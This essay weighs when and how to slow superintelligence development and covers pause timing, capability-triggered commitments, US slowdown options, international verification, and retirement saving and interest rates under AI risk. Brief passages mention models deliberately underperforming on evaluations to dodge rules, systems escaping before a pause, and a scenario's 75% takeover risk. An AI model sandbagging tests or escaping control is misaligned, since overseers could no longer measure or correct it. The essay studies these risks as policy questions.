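In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer any objection to his paper's conclusions by saying they are just what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that politicians or AI executives will use the paper to justify rushing. This is a fair worry about the paper's influence, but it doesn't show a mistake in the calculation.

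Häggström's objection about what people want is more damaging. Bostrom's model assumes that people want as many good years as possible. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, though one would be easy to run. If he is right, the model describes what very few people want.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody could opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told a reader with a similar complaint that an analysis of the options can help whoever makes the decision, as it would help a patient. That is true, but the people closest to making this decision run AI companies, and they stand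 to gain far more from a successful launch than most people do.

A launch could raise average life expectancy and still be unfair to most people. Suppose only 10% of people received the new medicine and the rest went on living another 40 years. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, so by the simplest comparison a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 77%, even though 90% of people would be risking their lives for no extra years.

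### Whether anyone can time a pause

A pause before deployment works only if someone recognises the right moment and has the power to stop. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing, and there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. Time horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so a pause that began a year too early would give researchers a system with about a tenth of the time horizon of the one they needed to study. If research at that stage cut the risk by only 5% a year, 1.3 years of it would remove about 6% of the risk, compared with 48% for a pause of the same length at the right time.

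Starting a pause too early mostly wastes time, but starting too late could be worse, because the pause might be useless if the system has already escaped or become too useful to withdraw. People who are unsure when to pause therefore have a reason to start somewhat early. They would then need to be able to extend the pause, which is hard if a competitor is only months behind.

### When benefits arrive before general intelligence

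In his first comparison, Bostrom treats superintelligence as the only way to get a much better life. But AI is already useful, and pausing work on more powerful systems wouldn't require switching off existing ones. Each benefit people can get from safer AI makes the gamble on superintelligence less attractive, because they have more to lose and less left to gain.

With a 50% risk and a 3% discount, the table of best delays gives 6.7 years if life after launch would be twice as good as life before it, and 11.3 years if it would be equally good. If today's kind of AI gradually provided the improvements expected from superintelligence, the best delay would rise from 6.7 years towards 11.3.

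Economic growth works the same way in Jones's model. Suppose γ is 2 and a dangerous AI would immediately make everyone infinitely rich without lengthening their lives. The highest risk worth taking is 7.1% if the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. That limit would fall to 4.8% if safer AI raised this growth to 4%.

Medicine makes the biggest difference. Jones's limit would be about 30% if only the dangerous AI could halve the death rate, but about 6% if safer AI had already halved it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a similar comparison that assumes AGI is available today. "Very low" here means a death rate that gives people a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

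| Death rate during the pause | Best pause, risk 20% | Best pause, risk 50% | Best pause, risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Very low | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Very low, with a 1.5% discount instead of 3% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Doubled | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The prospect of the new medicine can affect the decision before the medicine arrives. If people became confident that the risk of dying would fall by 90% within five years, they would expect about as many deaths during a 50-year delay as now occur in 9.5 years.

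Bostrom doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments need long trials. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will more likely rise, for example because AI helps someone make a biological weapon or start a war. More people would then die during a pause, even if the AI that companies were holding back never harmed anyone.

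## What should governments, companies and individuals do with the time?

Governments and AI companies should prepare measures they can start at short notice, and begin work now on any that will take years. People disagree about whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile, but nobody can choose a delay without the means to carry it out. Individuals should plan for a long life in a fairly ordinary world, as well as for a life that is short or very strange.

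The good period makes preparation harder. While AI is making people richer and healthier, they can easily see what they would lose by limiting it, but not what harm they would avoid, and every calm year makes the danger seem more remote. People may become willing to act only after something frightening happens, when less time is left. A scare that does little lasting damage can therefore be useful. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said the attack on Hugging Face gave him hope for this reason (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

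### Preparation time and the length of the gap

The table compares how long four kinds of measure have taken in the past with gaps of one, five and 20 years.

| Measure | Precedent | Time it took | One-year gap | Five-year gap | 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule | OpenAI's pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face | A few weeks | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| International agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first US draft (August 1965) to entry into force (March 1970) | About 4.5 years | Too late | Just ready | Ready |
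| Law | EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers over general-purpose AI (August 2026) | About 5.3 years | Too late | Just too late | Ready |
| Research programme | Apollo, from Kennedy's speech (May 1961) to the moon landing (July 1969) | About 8 years | Too late | Too late | Ready |

These results assume that work starts on the first day of the good period. If politicians spend the first year enjoying the benefits, the treaty also won't be finished within the five-year gap.

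Any single precedent is only a rough guide to how long this work will take. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, about two years after formal negotiations began in December 1986. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect about 17 years after its first working group. Apollo's engineers knew what success would look like, but nobody can yet describe a finished solution to alignment. AI may, however, speed up safety research.

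Passing a law doesn't guarantee that it works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

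### Planning for a range of dates

Nobody knows which column of the table applies, so a good plan has to work for several of them. According to Mowshowitz, a plan is bad if it needs more time than the early dates allow, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that people will need protection in one year, a 35% chance that they will need it in five, and a 40% chance that they will need it in 20. A law that takes six years to prepare would be ready in time only in the last case, so it has a 40% chance of being ready. A two-year pause that starts today covers only the one-year case, or 25%. Doing both raises the chance to 65%. If legislators could also cut the law's preparation time from six years to four, the two measures together would cover all three dates. (Being ready is only part of the problem, since a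 measure can be ready and still fail.)

The median date here is five years away, but a plan that takes exactly that long to prepare would leave people unprotected in a quarter of cases.

Mowshowitz's first test is very demanding. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027, and he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. By his standard, a plan for the early dates has to include a way to get more time.

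### Commitments that start at a measured capability

A government can prepare a measure now and start it when AI reaches a stated capability, which avoids having to guess the date. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme of this kind, in which developers would pause if evaluations found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought AGI companies should pause in that situation.

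People who disagree about timelines can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives and expect it to impose no burden for decades, while someone who expects AGI in 2028 can see the same rule as urgent.

The weakness is that measurement takes time. Suppose a government promises to act when models reach a time horizon of 100 hours, but testing, arguing about the results and issuing an order take six months. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models will have reached about 317 hours by then, or about 1,000 if the process takes a year.

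The government could compensate by setting the trigger lower. With a six-month delay, it would have to start at about 32 hours to act by the time models reach 100 hours. That is just above the 27 hours that public models had reached by November 2026. To allow for measurements that could be half the true value, it would need a trigger of about 16 hours, which models have already passed. A cautious trigger may therefore require action now, and people who agreed to it because it seemed distant might refuse to act.

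Similarly, the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but it warns that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached this one. People have already disagreed about whether AI has reached Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

Companies could also make a model perform badly on purpose to avoid triggering a rule. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

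Even an accurate test doesn't help if the results come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed US framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate new models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to evaluate models well and on time.

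### The request for tools to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

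That distinction made the statement easier to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a count in which almost 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. This is good evidence that people close to the technology take rapid acceleration seriously, but more than 90% of the staff at each company had not signed.

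Soares thought the statement was too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers that begins by saying a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes, when the engineers disagree about whether the bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing. Mowshowitz accepted that the wording was vague but thought a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

Some politicians want companies to start slowing down without waiting for the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

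### Four ways to slow American companies

A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow AI development.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later, and engineers could still make models cheaper to run |
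| Minimum shares of computing power | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Only older models for AI research | Use models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to judge which work counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk, as estimated by outside assessors, below a set level | Assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure |

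The group would start with a pause if the danger seemed close, then move to one of the middle two options, and adopt a risk limit once good assessors existed. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators can't easily distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable. A company has little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work if its competitors can read the results.

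At the current doubling time, a nine-month-old model has a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the newest one's. The age limit would therefore slow companies most when AI is improving fastest. If progress were slow, a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one and the limit would hardly slow companies, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept it.

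The group's example of a risk limit is much less reassuring. In it, rushing from the Automated Coder to TED-AI would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of a permanent AI takeover. A limit of roughly 1% per company per month might cut that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months produce a total risk of about 42%. For comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

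The group favors a global agreement over a slowdown in the United States alone mainly because it believes China would otherwise overtake the United States. It estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn partly from American models and methods. Slowing down in the United States alone would therefore gain about a year at most. *America First* also points out that the case for a global agreement depends on this belief about China. If the belief is wrong, the United States could slow down alone for longer.

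### Calls to pause now

In August, the AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to slow AI aggressively and immediately. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought a pause or substantial slowdown was incredibly urgent if a Superhuman AI Researcher was coming in 2027. Ideally, they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

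A pause that starts now passes Mowshowitz's first test better than any law could, but it fails his second if nothing follows it, because competitors catch up and the pressure to resume grows. A one-year pause is most useful if governments spend it developing ways to verify compliance with a longer agreement.

The AI Futures Project had already described such an agreement in July in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

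People would still get large benefits during the delay. The average person's real wealth would rise about 200-fold during the 2030s, which assumes extraordinary growth of about 70% a year. If growth were much lower, governments would find it harder to persuade people to keep waiting.

In this plan, companies publish all their AI research, and modified chips can run existing models but not train new ones. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed. This threat should stop spare chips from causing the sudden jump that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause.

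One reader praised the scenario's detail but doubted its politics. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only through a deal with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader also thought a government this worried would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to regulate them. *AI 2040* also now looks weak on Mowshowitz's first test, because it allows until 2030 for something its authors think could arrive in 2028.

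### Antitrust law and distrust between countries

Each company says it can't safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. But competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, an obstacle one OpenAI employee mentioned when he signed the July statement.

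In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against discussing a slowdown with competitors. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because no company would have to make a deal with a competitor. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not individual companies, should decide the pace.

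A law doesn't solve the same problem between countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking that each side follows them. The two countries are still far from this. After their presidents met in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, Voice of America reported.

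An agreement without checks would reward whichever side cheated. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to develop devices that monitor data centres' network connections, and to act early to prevent large hidden stocks of chips. This work is a good use of the next year, even for a government that hopes never to slow AI down, because the equipment will take time to install.

### What companies can do alone

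Companies can change their own rules within weeks, so those rules are the best protection if AI reaches general intelligence on the earliest predicted dates. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies try using 5–20% of their computing power for safety research now. Companies could also tell outside assessors about incidents, and about any training that made a model look safer than it was. The group admits that few will share such information voluntarily, because it could help competitors.

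Mowshowitz thinks AI companies would benefit from spending more on safety even if no rule required it. This is plausible, since OpenAI had to stop some of its training in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face. But a company pays for all of its safety work while people outside it get much of the benefit, so companies acting only in their own interest will probably spend too little.

Other companies mostly need to avoid becoming dependent on AI in ways they can't reverse. A firm that uses AI for accounting, for example, could keep enough trained staff to do the essential work by hand and have them practise once a year. If this costs 1% of the firm's annual budget and would prevent an outage from costing it half its annual budget, it is worth the money when the chance of such an outage is above 2% a year.

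### Resilience instead of slowing down

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mainly prepare to cope with whatever happens. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defences require, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking others that help if people stay in control. They also want governments to monitor risks and fund research that reduces uncertainty. They think that stopping AI from spreading is infeasible and that trying to would probably be counterproductive.

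"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic restrictions meant to guard against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For instance, rules that only a few large companies could satisfy might increase inequality and leave everyone dependent on those companies.

If there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI without restrictions, and restrictions would certainly prevent this, then they are worthwhile as long as losing control is more than nine times as bad as restricting a normal technology. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is more than nine times as bad. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that the chance is far below 10%, or that restrictions wouldn't prevent the loss of control and might even contribute to it.

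Resilience does well on Mowshowitz's second test, because better institutions and defences stay useful for decades. It does badly on the first, because few institutions can adapt within a year. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" instead of relying on predictions. That is much easier with a response already prepared, so their approach gives governments a reason to develop tools for slowing AI, even if Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using those tools today. Both sides also want better measurements of what AI can do.

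### Saving for a future that may not come

Some people who expect AI to transform the world have stopped saving for retirement. Soares has not paid into his pension for about ten years, and thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reproduces a Business Insider report on several AI researchers who have also stopped saving for retirement. Kokotajlo told Business Insider that he had less money every year.

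Elon Musk reaches the same conclusion from the opposite prediction. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects so much abundance that savings won't matter. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) is also optimistic about AI but argues that the basic laws of economics will still apply. Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* reports that seven experts in AI and personal finance all advised people to keep saving, partly because the gains may not reach everyone.

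Let q be the probability that savings will be worthless by retirement, whether because of catastrophe or abundance. If a sum would otherwise grow to V, its expected value is (1 − q) × V. At a return of 4% a year above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $35,000 in 32 years. If q is 50%, the expected value is about $17,500, which is still more than the original $10,000.

Money also matters more to people who have little of it. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement Because He's Afraid*, puts the average US retiree's state pension at $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year. Consider a 35-year-old with $70,000 a year to spend or save, who will retire at 67 and live another 25 years if the world stays ordinary.

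| | Saves $10,000 a year | Saves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending while working | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Yearly spending in retirement | About $65,000 | About $25,000 |

If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, as in the γ = 1 version of Jones's model, saving nothing instead of $10,000 a year gains 32 × ln(70/60), or about 4.9 units, over the working years. In an ordinary world, it loses 25 × ln(65.3/25.1), or about 23.9 units, in retirement. Saving is therefore better if (1 − q) × 23.9 is more than 4.9, which means q must be below about 79%.

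The 35-year-old has only two choices in this calculation. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests a more flexible rule, which is to multiply normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI won't arrive first. Someone who puts that probability at 60% would save 60% as much as usual. The next table gives the amount that maximises expected wellbeing for the same 35-year-old.

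| Chance that savings will be worthless (q) | Best yearly saving at a 4% return | Best yearly saving at a 2% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $27,200 | $24,500 |
| 20% | $23,100 | $20,100 |
| 50% | $15,200 | $11,700 |
| 80% | $4,000 | Nothing |

The rule works well up to about 50%. At 80%, following it means saving too much, because the state pension already covers the worst of the remaining risk. The amounts in the table are high because the calculation leaves out impatience, children and rent, so the proportions are more useful than the dollar figures.

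Soares's decision makes sense if he is nearly certain of disaster before he retires, but not if his q is only a little over 50%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) considers much lower odds and notes that people would still have an almost 90% chance of being here in 2030. The danger before 2030 should barely change how much someone with that estimate saves, though later risks would still matter.

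People might also need their savings for longer than they expect. If medicine improved enough for the same person to live 45 years after retirement instead of 25, their savings would provide about $30,000 a year on top of the state pension, down from $40,000. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but not to make everything free has a reason to save more.

Savings are useful before retirement too. Annapurna (2026) asked an online forum, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reader replied that they had become more careful with money to get through a strange period. The reader argued that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they would have their whole life ahead of them.

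### Training and careers

A long training course is a similar gamble, because the student pays first and benefits later. If there is a 5% chance each year that AI makes a profession's skills worthless, the skills have about a 66% chance of still being valuable after eight years of training, and a 90% chance after two. If the yearly chance is 20%, those figures fall to about 17% after eight years and 64% after two.

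These figures are a reason to prefer training that gives usable qualifications in stages. A student who expects a 20% yearly risk might choose a two-year nursing qualification and decide later whether to continue, instead of a course that gives no qualification until its eighth year. The nursing qualification would also be useful if AI progresses slowly. People who enjoy the training lose less if the job disappears.

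The people in the Business Insider report made more dramatic choices. One data scientist advised clever people to become cool and attractive, because AI would make intelligence less scarce. A safety researcher who uses the name Henry gave up dating to concentrate on his work and donates a third of his income to AI safety organisations. He also planned a shelter against engineered diseases that would hold three years of food and cost less than $10,000. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will pose an existential threat within a few years, so he is preparing in case efforts to prevent it fail.

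People who want to reduce the danger have to decide when their work will matter most. If loss of control is two years away, an engineer can help more by joining a safety team now than by starting a five-year doctorate. If it is 20 years away, the doctorate may be better. Since nobody knows how long it will be, the field needs some people on each path, and each person can choose according to their skills.

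### Fear of nuclear war and saving

The economist Joel Slemrod used the threat of nuclear war to test whether fear of catastrophe reduces saving. He reasoned that people who expect less of a future are less willing to postpone spending (*Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, 1986). His early US results supported this, but he didn't consider them conclusive (*Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, 1982).

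*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. It estimated that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. Countries differ in many other ways, so this could be a coincidence. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found a similar pattern among individual Americans in 1990, after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

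The size of the effect is doubtful. In 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years, and by 1989 only 29% did. Based on the estimate from 20 countries, that decline should have raised saving by about nine percentage points. Instead, American households were saving a smaller share of their income by the end of the decade, so other influences must have been stronger.

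About half of Americans once thought the war was at least as likely as not, but it didn't happen. An American who was 35 in 1983 and stopped saving because they expected it would have turned 67 in 2015, in an ordinary world, with less money for retirement. This doesn't mean that fears about AI are wrong.

### What interest rates reveal about expectations

If enough people stopped saving because of AI, interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that this should happen whether people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

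A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%, and certain growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%.

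Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, later growth has been faster when real interest rates were higher. In the original online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. In August, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3%, close to an 18-year high. But investors mostly blamed heavy borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and the US government's deficit was about 6% of national output.

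Even the effect of AI companies' borrowing on long-term yields is disputed. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that these yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, and concludes that government deficits are the main influence on them. However, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply in October, when investors sold AI shares and bought government bonds for safety.

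A yield of 3% fits an ordinary future, but it can't rule out a modest chance of explosive growth or extinction. If investors saw a 10% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year in 20 years' time, the 30-year yield would rise from 3% to only about 3.3%, using the figures above. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would have almost the same effect. Changes in deficits could easily hide a difference that small. A 50% chance of the jump in growth would raise the yield to about 5.1%, which would be much harder to miss.

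The theory may also be wrong about how people respond. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought expensive new treatments that greatly extended life, for example, people might save more to afford them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) suggests people might also save because wealth could have strategic value once AI arrives. In that model, people accept lower returns on productive investments, yet interest rates still rise.

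Markets' reactions to new AI models go against the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

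In the simplest model, the fall in yields means that each release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider more ordinary explanations, such as AI shifting income towards wealthy people, who save more of it, or improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right, so falling yields are evidence that investors take AI seriously, but don't indicate when it will transform the economy.

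An individual saver can still use the current rate without knowing its cause. At 3% above inflation, $10,000 in 30-year bonds grows to about $24,300 in today's money. If the saver thinks there is a 50% chance that the money will be worthless by then, the expected value is about $12,100. It would equal the original $10,000 if that chance were about 59%.
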